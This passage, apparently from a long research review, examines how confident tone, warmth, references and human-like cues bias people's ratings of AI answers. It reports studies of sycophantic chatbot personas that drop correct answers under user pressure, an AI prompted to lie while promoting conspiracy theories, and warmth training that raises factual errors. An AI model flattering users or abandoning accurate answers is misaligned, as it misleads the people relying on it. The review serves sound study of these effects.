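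The choice of scale can also affect the conclusion. In the lenient example, the gap between acceptance of true and false answers shrinks from 60 percentage points to 50. A researcher using a standard analysis of the percentages could conclude that warmth made raters less sensitive to correctness, even though d′ barely changes. d′ is usually more informative, but it relies on the assumption that impressions of true and false answers follow normal curves of equal width.

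People can also become worse at telling true from false without becoming more lenient. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, participants judged whether news headlines were true. Time pressure lowered their estimated discrimination ability from 1.44 to 1.17 and their overall accuracy from 72.7 to 69.6 per cent, but did not change their general tendency to answer "true".

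*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same method to AI advice. It counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, but only when the person initially disagreed with the AI. This prevents people who already held the AI's view from being counted as persuaded.

### What a finding of no effect needs

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for proof that an effect is absent, as Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests*. A small study can miss a large bias, and no statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero. A study can only show that any effect is probably too small to matter, which requires the researchers to specify how large an effect would matter.

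This threshold is the *smallest effect of interest*. In medicine, it may come from patients' own reports. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients begin to say they feel slightly better after a change of 9 millimetres. AI ratings have no equally natural threshold, because it depends on how the ratings are used. A bias of two percentage points could reverse the order of two closely matched models but make no practical difference to a user deciding whether to believe one answer.

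*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Suppose raters accept 30 per cent of false answers with a neutral tone. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 45 per cent, a study needs about 160 independent judgements per condition. Detecting a rise to 35 per cent takes nearly 1,400. Twenty judgements by one rater provide less information than twenty by different people, so real studies often need more. But large studies can find statistically significant effects of little importance. In *When Should I Trust This?*, learning whether an answer was right lowered trust more after high-confidence displays than after low-confidence ones. The difference was highly significant but was only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

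An *equivalence test* looks for evidence that an effect is negligible, rather than evidence that it exists. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes the common version, called two one-sided tests. The researchers set a lower and an upper limit, between which they would regard any effect as negligible. One test then checks whether the data rule out an effect above the upper limit, and the other checks whether they rule out one below the lower limit. If both tests succeed, the researchers can conclude that the effect is too small to matter. At the usual 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

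Bharadwaj and colleagues found that human raters chose the more sycophantic answer in about half of 100 pairs. If the figure was exactly 50, the 90 per cent confidence interval would run from about 42 to 58 per cent. If the researchers had decided in advance that only a preference of at least 60 per cent in either direction mattered, the result would pass an equivalence test. With a threshold of 55 per cent, it would fail, and the study would be inconclusive. A study would need about 860 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the stricter test if raters had no preference.

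A *Bayes factor* expresses the same evidence as a ratio. It divides the probability of the data if there is no effect by their probability if there is an effect of a stated size or range of sizes. If raters choose the sycophantic answer 50 times out of 100, that result is about 7.7 times as probable with no preference as with a true rate of 60 per cent. Against a true rate of 55 per cent, the ratio is only about 1.7, which is too weak to distinguish no preference from a small one. A Bayes factor in favour of no effect therefore means little unless the researchers state the effect size or range they compared it with.

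## Does a confident manner hide errors from human raters?

At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, Hosking and colleagues presented an early experiment on whether a confident tone makes raters overlook errors. They expected people to believe confident-sounding claims more readily and to take complex language as a sign that the writer was knowledgeable.

### Which errors lower an overall score

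The study first examined which errors people penalise when they give an answer a single score. It used 900 answers, taken from four language models and a set of human-written reference texts, to three kinds of task: summarising a news article, writing a product description and explaining how to do something. One group of online workers checked the answers for ten kinds of error. Another group scored them from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score.

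Refusing a reasonable request lowered raters' scores most. Factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered them much less. Raters may have cared less about facts, or they may have missed many of the errors. The error-checkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and a regression tends to understate the importance of anything that people measure unreliably.

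Raters also had trouble judging each kind of error separately. The instructions told them to do so, and gave the example of a correct but irrelevant reply, which should still pass on factuality. But raters wrongly marked misplaced answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, though they marked them no more harshly for repetition, refusal or formatting. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed an early opinion of the whole answer, which then influenced their verdict on each type of error.

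### Confident answers and missed errors

In the main experiment, five models answered the same kinds of request, either with no special instruction or with one of four hidden ones. The assertive instruction told the model to write authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well. The cautious one told it to sound defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. The other two asked for long words and technical terms, or for language suited to a child. The researchers collected 7,200 annotations, including quality checks, for the resulting 1,500 answers. Ratings of tone confirmed that the instructions had worked as intended. The researchers used their own error checks as the reference ratings.

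The cautious instruction made refusals far more common, and the researchers excluded them from the main comparison. They report that including refusals would not have changed the conclusions much. The table shows the share of the remaining answers that contained a factual error, according to the raters and according to the researchers. The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Hidden instruction | Raters reported | Researchers found | Difference (points) |
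|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | −16.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | −5.4 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | −22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | −19.9 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | −14.3 |

Whatever the tone, raters reported fewer faulty answers than the researchers found. Raters reported the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the reverse. For every 100 faulty answers the researchers found in each group, raters reported about 57 among the cautious answers, 21 among those written without a special instruction, and 9 among the assertive ones. By the cue-effect formula, the assertive instruction made raters understate the error rate by 6 points more than they did with no special instruction, and by 17 points more than with the cautious instruction.

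Raters reported about as many errors in complex answers as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. Contrary to expectation, raters were, if anything, too trusting of simple language.

Raters also missed repetition in assertive answers, marking 1.2 per cent of them as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5 per cent. People can notice repetition without checking facts, so the effort of checking can't be the whole explanation. A halo effect would fit this result better, though the numbers behind it are small.

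Assertiveness correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity). Different people rated assertiveness and quality, so the correlation isn't just a result of generous raters marking everything high. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether raters reward confidence or good answers come across as confident. The hidden instructions make the cause even harder to identify, because the cautious one often produced answers that were worse in substance, as in the sloe gin example.

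Hosking and colleagues also found that, at a given quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores by another method. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality. The evidence is weak, since the two models also differ in size, developer and training data.

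### Weaknesses in the evidence

The researchers who supplied the reference ratings had also written the hidden instructions, and they expected a particular result. They could often have guessed from an answer's tone which instruction had produced it. If they looked harder for mistakes in the confident answers, the gap between their ratings and the raters' would have widened.

Their sample was also small. The percentages match 6 faulty answers out of 48 for the cautious instruction, 12 out of 59 for no instruction and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one. If the samples are treated as independent, the 17-point difference between assertive and cautious answers has a standard error of about 8 points, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. The 6-point difference between the assertive instruction and no instruction could easily be due to chance.

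The subtraction is also flawed, because the assertive answers contained more errors to miss. If raters had caught 21 per cent of faulty answers regardless of tone, they would have understated the error rate by about 10 points for the cautious answers and 19 for the assertive ones. That 9-point gap would account for more than half of the 17-point difference. But raters would then have reported errors in about 3 per cent of the cautious answers and 5 per cent of the assertive ones, and they actually reported 7 and 2 per cent. This reversal is the best evidence in the study that raters judged the two kinds of answer differently.

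Something other than tone may still explain this. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. Their errors may also have been easier to spot, since a glaring mistake in a short reply stands out more than one wrong quantity in a long recipe. Comparing raters with experts controls for the number of errors, but not for how hard they are to find. To rule out a difference in difficulty, a study would have to put the same error into a confident answer and a hesitant one.

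The raters' working conditions also matter. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked for errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes reading two answers and checking each for seven kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues thought that trained and better-motivated raters might do better.

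### The same answer with and without a hedge

Later experiments have mostly measured whether users believe an answer or act on it, not how many errors paid annotators report. They therefore test the idea behind the 2024 result without repeating the study. Most participants were lay people, and much of the material came from AI systems of 2023 and 2024, so the experiments provide little evidence about how experts would rate current models.

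Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, altered only the opening words of an answer and kept the rest of its content the same. In a preregistered experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI help. The other three saw responses that the researchers had obtained from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as the output of a fictional search engine. The responses were right for four questions and wrong for four.

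One of those three groups saw only confident responses, which began with "Yes" or "No". For the other two, half the responses began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which responses to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

| Group | Gave the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
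|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made participants agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The people without AI help were the most accurate, which is unsurprising because half the AI's answers were wrong. About 93 per cent of them searched the internet, compared with 19 per cent of those who saw the unhedged responses.

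An exploratory analysis separated right answers from wrong ones. In the group with first-person hedges, people accepted 92.2 per cent of the AI's correct answers when it sounded sure and 89.2 per cent when it hedged. For wrong answers, the figures were 56.4 and 48.0 per cent. Discrimination (d′), a signal-detection measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.26 without a hedge and 1.29 with one. A hedge on a particular answer therefore made people stricter but hardly any more discerning. With impersonal hedges, d′ fell from about 1.18 to 0.91 because people also rejected many more of the correct answers.

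Yet people in the first-person group were more accurate overall than those who never saw a hedge. Part of the gain came on questions where the AI didn't hedge. When the AI was wrong and sounded sure, the first-person group answered 43.6 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 33.0 per cent for the group without hedges. Perhaps people are more careful with everything an assistant tells them if it sometimes expresses doubt. The participants may have been unusually careful to begin with, since Kim and colleagues had excluded 252 of 656 responses under preset data-quality rules.

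Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for answers introduced by different phrases. The rate was 0 per cent after "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84 per cent after "I am sure it's" and 96 per cent after "I am certain it's". Every reported figure is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. Differences between neighbouring phrases may therefore be chance, but the difference between the first and last is too large to be.

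A follow-up, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), found the same tendency in several languages. People relied on confidently worded answers 65 per cent of the time on average. The study estimates how often a user would rely on a confident wrong answer by multiplying reliance rates like this one by each model's overconfidence rate. This assumes people rely on confident wording equally often whether the answer is right or wrong, so it would overstate the danger for users who can spot some of the errors.

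### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at judging whether they were right, even though an explanation gives readers something to check. The 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

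The researchers measured discrimination as how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this scale, 0.5 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but readers could get little of it from the text.

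In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the model's stated confidence and the length of its explanation. Long explanations had median lengths of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People gave higher estimates when the model sounded surer and when it wrote more. But their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. These data are about four times as probable if length has no effect on discrimination as if it has one (a Bayes factor of about 4), which is moderate evidence for no effect.

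These participants were poorly equipped to check what they read. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's original answers to those questions were right 39 per cent of the time. A physicist might well have found the longer physics explanations useful.

The effect of stated confidence is also harder to isolate than in the hedging experiment, because Steyvers and colleagues asked the models to write new explanations at each confidence level. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and the model correctly answers that they then have the same velocity. The long, unsure explanation speculated that the carts might move in different directions, so a reader who lost confidence there was reacting to a bad argument as well as a hesitant tone. Only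 the nine-word responses varied the stated confidence without also varying the reasoning.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of explanations in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. The researchers varied whether the AI's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

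Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it didn't or when there was no explanation. This suggests that they were reading the explanations and could use a visible flaw. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the result depends heavily on those three texts.

### References that few people check

A reference is evidence only if it supports the claim, and readers can't tell whether it does without looking at it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether references raise trust even when they are irrelevant. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five references. Some participants saw relevant web pages as references, and others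 saw pages chosen at random from those found for earlier participants' questions. The researchers added the references after the chatbot had written its answer, so the references did not affect the text.

People trusted answers with references more than answers without them, and one reference did as much as five. They trusted answers with random references less than answers with relevant ones, so they did not judge only by whether references were present. Participants had to hover over a reference's number to see where it led, and they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with references. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because checking reduced their trust or because they were already suspicious of those answers.

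Ding and colleagues conclude that even random references raise trust, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the general effect. The direct comparison they describe between random references and none covers only answers whose references people had checked, and it found no significant difference in trust (an average of 7.55 with random references and 7.73 with none). Their test of the number of references also treats about 3,000 ratings from some 300 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Participants wrote their own questions, so the study did not record whether they trusted correct answers more than wrong ones.

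## Do warm and agreeable personas earn better ratings than their answers deserve?

A chatbot can phrase an answer in a friendly way without changing what it claims, but being agreeable by telling users they are right does change its claims. Most experiments on friendliness or agreeableness have asked people how much they trust, like or respect a chatbot, and few have compared those ratings with the accuracy of its answers.

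### A friendly assistant that gave false information

*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026, Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication) reports a preregistered experiment in which 477 people used a health chatbot that gave them false information. The researchers told participants they were helping test a new AI assistant. Each person sent the chatbot one prompt from a prepared list, read its answer and rated how credible it was (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

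According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help you*, people trusted a conversational chatbot more than a flat version and were more likely to believe what it told them. The conversational version made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, while the flat version gave instant, impersonal replies.

Liao and Sundar explain the result through the *negative machine heuristic*, which they define as the perception that machines are mechanistic, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. A user who applies this heuristic is somewhat suspicious of a chatbot. A chatbot that makes small talk doesn't seem mechanical, so the user is less likely to apply the heuristic and becomes less suspicious. In this account, a conversational style makes people doubt a claim less without giving them any new reason to believe it.

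The experiment is better evidence for the effect than for the explanation. Liao and Sundar randomly assigned the chatbot's style, but they could only observe, not assign, the rules of thumb people applied. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, they credited a different rule of thumb, the social presence heuristic, which is based on the sense of dealing with someone rather than something. Both could contribute, since a chatbot that feels like a person also feels less like a machine.

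The researchers also varied whether people could check the answer. One group had no way to check, and another saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third group had to click a verification button before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to click it, which about half did. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. The warning icon did not lower trust, and making the button available had little effect by itself.

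People who chose to click may already have doubted the answer, as may those who inspected references in Ding and colleagues' experiment. The compulsory check avoids this problem because the researchers decided who had to use it. But since the information was false, the experiment can't show whether the check helps people recognize false answers or makes them distrust true ones too.

The main result has the same limitation, because the experiment varied the chatbot's style and the means of checking, but not whether its information was true. It can show that a conversational style makes people more willing to believe false health claims, but not whether they became worse at telling true claims from false ones or more inclined to believe claims in general. It also can't show which part of the style mattered, because small talk, memory and typing speed all changed together.

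### Warm versions of right and wrong answers

*The Decision to Verify* tested the effect of warmth on 199 people, who answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right about three and wrong about the other three. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito. The warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and closed with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

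When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people chose its answer. For someone with a 50 per cent chance of agreeing with a chatbot that wasn't warm, that means a rise to about 67 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase in the odds to a fourfold one (p = 0.030).

The paper presents this as evidence that warmth increases overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong answers. But the estimated effect was similar for right answers, with warmth multiplying the odds of agreement by about 1.9 when the chatbot was right and by about 2.1 when it was wrong. Only the second estimate was statistically significant (the first had p = 0.057), but the difference between them is far too small to mean anything. If both estimates are roughly correct, the warm style made people more inclined to agree with the chatbot in general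 and had little effect on their ability to tell when it was wrong. Across all answers, the effect on agreement was not significant (p = 0.077).

Warmth also had no significant effect on how many questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong. Agreement can rise without accuracy falling because each question had two other wrong options. A person who switches from one of those to the chatbot's wrong answer agrees with it more but is no less accurate. The study could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy, though. It estimated that warmth lowered the odds of a correct answer by about a quarter, but the margin of error ran from a fall of more than half to a rise of about a third.

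The statistical adjustments make these figures harder to interpret. The researchers adjusted for how much participants trusted chatbots and how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot, but measured both after participants had seen the answers. If the warm style works by increasing trust, adjusting for trust removes part of the effect. Someone who has just rejected an answer may also decide that the question was too hard for a chatbot. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups without these adjustments would have avoided both problems.

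The contrast between the styles was also modest. Participants rated the warm chatbot's warmth at 5.66 on average and the neutral one's at 4.78, so even the neutral version seemed fairly friendly. Warmth did not significantly change whether people checked the answers elsewhere. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never did.

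### Four personas of one model

Neither of these chatbots could side with the user, because neither was given the user's opinion. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied personas that differed in how readily they agreed with the user. They ran one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with three different system prompts and with none.

The *objective* persona had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, point out flaws in the user's reasoning and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. It was also meant to be respectful and not needlessly disagreeable. The *soft-sycophantic* persona acknowledged the user's view first and disagreed only very gently. The *hard-sycophantic* persona had instructions to agree with and validate the user even at the expense of accuracy, and to back down when the user pushed back. The *baseline* had no persona instructions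 and showed the model's normal behavior.

Naveed and Fain first ran the personas through automated tests. In some, a user asked for advice about a personal situation or stated an opinion, and another AI model judged whether the reply affirmed the user and whether it accepted the user's assumptions without question. In others, the personas answered neutral exam questions, or answered questions about common misconceptions while a simulated user kept challenging them and arguing for a wrong answer.

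| Persona | Affirmed the user | Accepted the user's assumptions | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1% | 20.3% | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 78.4% | 50.5% | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94.3% | 58.8% | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94.3% | 71.6% | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions, so the personas can be compared within a column but not across columns. All four were about equally accurate when nobody argued with them. Under pressure, the objective persona still gave the right answer about four times in five, while the hard-sycophantic one abandoned nearly all of its right answers. When Naveed and Fain presented the same personal conflict from each side in turn, the hard-sycophantic persona also told both parties that they were not at fault in 63 per cent of cases, compared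 with 19 per cent for the objective persona.

In the first user study, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals with one of the personas, then rated the assistant on five-point scales. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The objective persona had held up best under pressure in the automated tests, but it scored between 0.71 and 0.81 points lower for respect than the other three, after statistical adjustment, and between 0.47 and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. For trust, it scored 0.52 points lower than the baseline.

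Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap, but they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. The accuracy figures come from simulated arguments over factual questions, while the ratings come from real conversations about proposals that have no correct answer. Participants therefore never saw the hard-sycophantic persona abandon a fact and had no chance to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Naveed and Fain say they are not claiming that people did.

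Respect and satisfaction also depend partly on manner, so a low score for either isn't necessarily a mistake. Trust is closer to a judgement of quality. If participants took the trust question to mean "Would this assistant give me correct information?", they ranked the baseline higher for reliability than a persona that was 22 points more accurate under pressure. But they had little to judge by except how the assistant talked to them.

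### A penalty for objectivity, with no extra reward for flattery

Neither sycophantic persona earned significantly higher ratings than the baseline. If people simply liked an assistant more the more it agreed with them, the hard-sycophantic persona should have earned the highest ratings.

One possible reason is that the baseline was already agreeable. When users said that they really liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 95 per cent of the comparisons that showed any difference, compared with 65 per cent for the objective persona and slightly under 95 per cent for each sycophantic persona. The baseline also averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, which may have left little room for improvement. With about 50 people per persona, the study could also have missed a small advantage for flattery. Developers who compared only the default model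 with a more flattering version would have found no difference, and might have concluded that agreeableness doesn't affect ratings.

Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. The objective persona did seem more likely to lower people's confidence, which fell in 13.9 per cent of its discussions and 3.6 per cent of the baseline's. But the overall test for falls in confidence narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they had examined, so the difference is uncertain. If the difference is real, people may have rated the objective persona lower partly because it unsettled them.

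A second study tested whether agreeable feedback leads to worse work. Each of 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one telling a property manager about noisy neighbours. They then revised their drafts using feedback from one of the personas. People with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic one. But an AI grader that had no information about which persona had helped gave the final emails similar quality scores on a scale from 0 to 5.

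The margins of error on this null result rule out a difference of more than about 0.2 points between the baseline and any other persona. But the average improvement from first draft to last was only 0.3 points, so a difference of 0.2 would still be large by comparison. The emails were short and may have been easy to write, which would have left an honest critic little to add. On this task at least, the grader detected no loss to users who preferred an agreeable assistant.

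Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their prompts changed tone and agreement together. The objective persona disagreed more often, and it may also have sounded colder when it did. Separating the two effects would take a factorial design that crosses tone (warm or curt) with agreement. If people marked down both warm and curt disagreement, they would be objecting to the disagreement itself. If they marked down only curt disagreement, a developer could make the model's tone warmer without making it less honest.

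### Does agreement raise ratings?

Other experiments focus on the position the AI takes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, studied advice about conflicts between people. Sycophantic responses raised ratings of response quality by 0.38 points and trust in the AI's performance by 0.29 points. They also made people more willing to use the AI again (by 0.51 points), more convinced that they had been in the right (1.08), and less likely to try to repair the relationship (0.53).

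Whether those higher quality ratings were undeserved depends on what counts as good advice. A quarrel between friends has no agreed right answer, and sometimes the person asking is in the right. But the advice made people surer of themselves and less inclined to make peace, and they still rated it as better. A rating given at the end of the conversation can't reflect what happens afterwards, so someone who values the relationship might rate the advice differently a month later.

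It is easier to judge whether an AI's answers deserve their ratings when the topic is a conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans in total discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The researchers instructed the AI to argue for or against the theory, and their prompts allowed it to lie. Participants rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it, and reported greater trust in AI afterwards.

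If an "informative" answer is one that leaves people better informed, those ratings were backwards. Participants hadn't made up their minds, so agreement with their existing views can't fully explain the ratings. Arguments for a theory may be more enjoyable to listen to, since they offer hidden connections and surprising evidence, while debunking often offers a dull explanation. An AI that is free to lie can also invent evidence that sounds strong, and listeners who can't check it can be partly excused for being impressed. When Costello and colleagues told the model to provide only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that its persuasiveness came more from false claims than from a pleasant manner, though persuasiveness is not the same as high ratings.

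In the comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues, human raters chose the more sycophantic of two answers only about half the time. Those raters were judging answers to somebody else's question, whereas the people who sought advice about a conflict were reading about themselves. People presumably enjoy being told they are right more than reading that a stranger is right. If so, paid annotators who judge other people's conversations may underestimate how much users like being flattered, while users' own thumbs-up ratings may fully reflect it.

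### Warm training and factual errors

In the studies discussed so far, the researchers made warmth unrelated to accuracy. But training a model to be warm may also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this with five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style meant to preserve their content, and trained each model further on the results.

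To confirm that the models had become warmer, the researchers used a small language model to calculate how much more probable a text is after the words "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of the same work, describes this measure in more detail. Human raters also judged the retrained models' replies to be warmer than those of the original models.

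Each model answered questions with known answers before and after the warmth training. The share of wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, adjusted for differences between models and tasks, was 7.43 points.

Accounts of these results often mix up percentages and percentage points. If an error rate rises from 10 to 15 per cent, it rises by 5 percentage points, but the model makes 50 per cent more errors. The press release from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, says the warm models made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". The paper's abstract instead gives 10 to 30 percentage points, but all four task averages are below that range. The relative increase in errors averaged 60.3 per cent across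 the tasks and was largest where the original models had made few errors.

The errors also occurred on plain questions with no opinion attached, which is where the average of 7.43 points comes from. The press release gives the example of a user who asks whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic, without expressing any doubt. The original model said yes and called the evidence overwhelming, while the warm model said that there were many differing opinions and that some people had doubts.

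When users stated a false belief about the answer, the gap widened, and the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and it narrowed to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for or deference to the model.

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the five models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of the conditions tested. The warm models' replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only slightly, to 6.99 points. The warm models did about as well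 as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in general knowledge for Llama-8b. The training seems mainly to have changed how the models used their knowledge in conversation, rather than removing it.

Ibrahim and colleagues had expected this because of how people write. Friends soften hard truths and avoid contradicting each other, so warm language tends to appear alongside evasion in the human text that models learn from. A model that learns to write warmly may also learn to be evasive. But their warm style included validation, which is close to agreement, so part of the damage may come from training models to affirm people rather than from a friendly tone. They acknowledge that the cold style may also have differed from the warm one in ways other than warmth.

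A developer can ask for warmth in the system prompt instead of retraining the model. The preprint tested this with two models and found smaller and less consistent effects than with retraining, but errors still rose by as much as 14 points for one model and 12 for the other when the user had stated a false belief. Most rating experiments create personas with prompts or rewritten answers, so the figures for retrained models may overstate how much accuracy such personas lose.

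If a warm model makes more errors than its neutral counterpart, raters who give both the same score for accuracy have overrated the warm one. A company that sees equal scores in a user survey could easily conclude that the warmer persona is just as accurate. Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *The Decision to Verify*, found that users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse.

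Ibrahim and colleagues compared each warm model with its own original version, so their result doesn't mean that users should distrust every friendly chatbot. The products users choose between also differ in size, age and training, and the friendlier one may well be more accurate. Friendliness would be a useful warning sign only if friendlier chatbots were also less accurate among the products people actually use.

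### Users and tasks that do not reward warmth

If different people want different manners from an assistant, a developer could match the persona to the user's personality. Measurements of users' traits offer only weak support for this so far. Cheng and colleagues tested whether traits changed the effect of sycophantic advice. Sycophancy seemed to affect conscientious people's quality ratings more strongly, but the result only just reached significance (p = 0.049) and did not survive a correction for the number of traits and outcomes tested. The correction did not remove the finding that people with a more favourable attitude to AI became more convinced that they were right after sycophantic advice. This finding concerns people's views of the technology, so it is little evidence about whether an outgoing user would prefer an outgoing chatbot. A proper test would measure personality first and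 then assign warm and reserved personas at random.

Some evidence suggests that warmth doesn't always help. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured how human-like the tone was in answers that people had already compared, and found that in many contexts people preferred the less human-like answer. Because the researchers analysed existing answers, the human-like ones may also have been wordier or less useful. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that raters always reward a human-like tone. *The Decision to Verify* also cites Xiao and colleagues (2024), who found that warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots, although a warmer chatbot seemed less risky to them.

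Warmth may work especially poorly in customer service. A University of South Florida study found that empathy from customer-service bots irritated users. Someone who wants a refund may feel that sympathy delays it, or may find sympathy from a machine insincere. That user could fairly give the bot a low satisfaction score, but a low accuracy score for a correct explanation of the refund policy would show a bias against warmth.

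## Do faces, voices and labels change how an AI's answers are judged?

Researchers can add a face, a voice or an authorship label to an answer without changing its words, which they can't do with a warm or confident tone. Faces, voices and the word "I" are *anthropomorphic cues*, features that make a system seem human. Labels can have the opposite effect when they remind readers that a machine wrote the text.

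### The same answer, read aloud

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested whether a voice and the pronoun "I" affect how people judge a chatbot's answers. The 2,165 participants, all in the United States, clicked a button to send what looked like a chatbot 20 prepared questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same answers apart from the opening words, which were either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". About half the participants only read the answers, while the rest also heard a synthetic female voice read them out. After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it elsewhere.

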